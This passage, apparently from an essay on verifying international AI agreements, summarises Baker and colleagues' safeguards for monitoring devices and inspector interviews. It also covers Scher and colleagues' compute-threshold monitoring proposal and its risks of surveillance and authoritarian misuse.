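Baker and colleagues suggest several protections. Both sides could examine the monitoring devices for hidden functions and keep them off the internet, and inspectors could limit interviews to agreed questions. Better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

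These protections would be easier to provide at a few hundred large data centres than at every university laboratory and small company with a rack of chips. Lowering the size limit would reduce the exempt capacity, but it would also put more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI under surveillance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse their proposal for authoritarian purposes. They also say that if the limit fell far enough to include consumer computers, it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and trying to would not be morally desirable.
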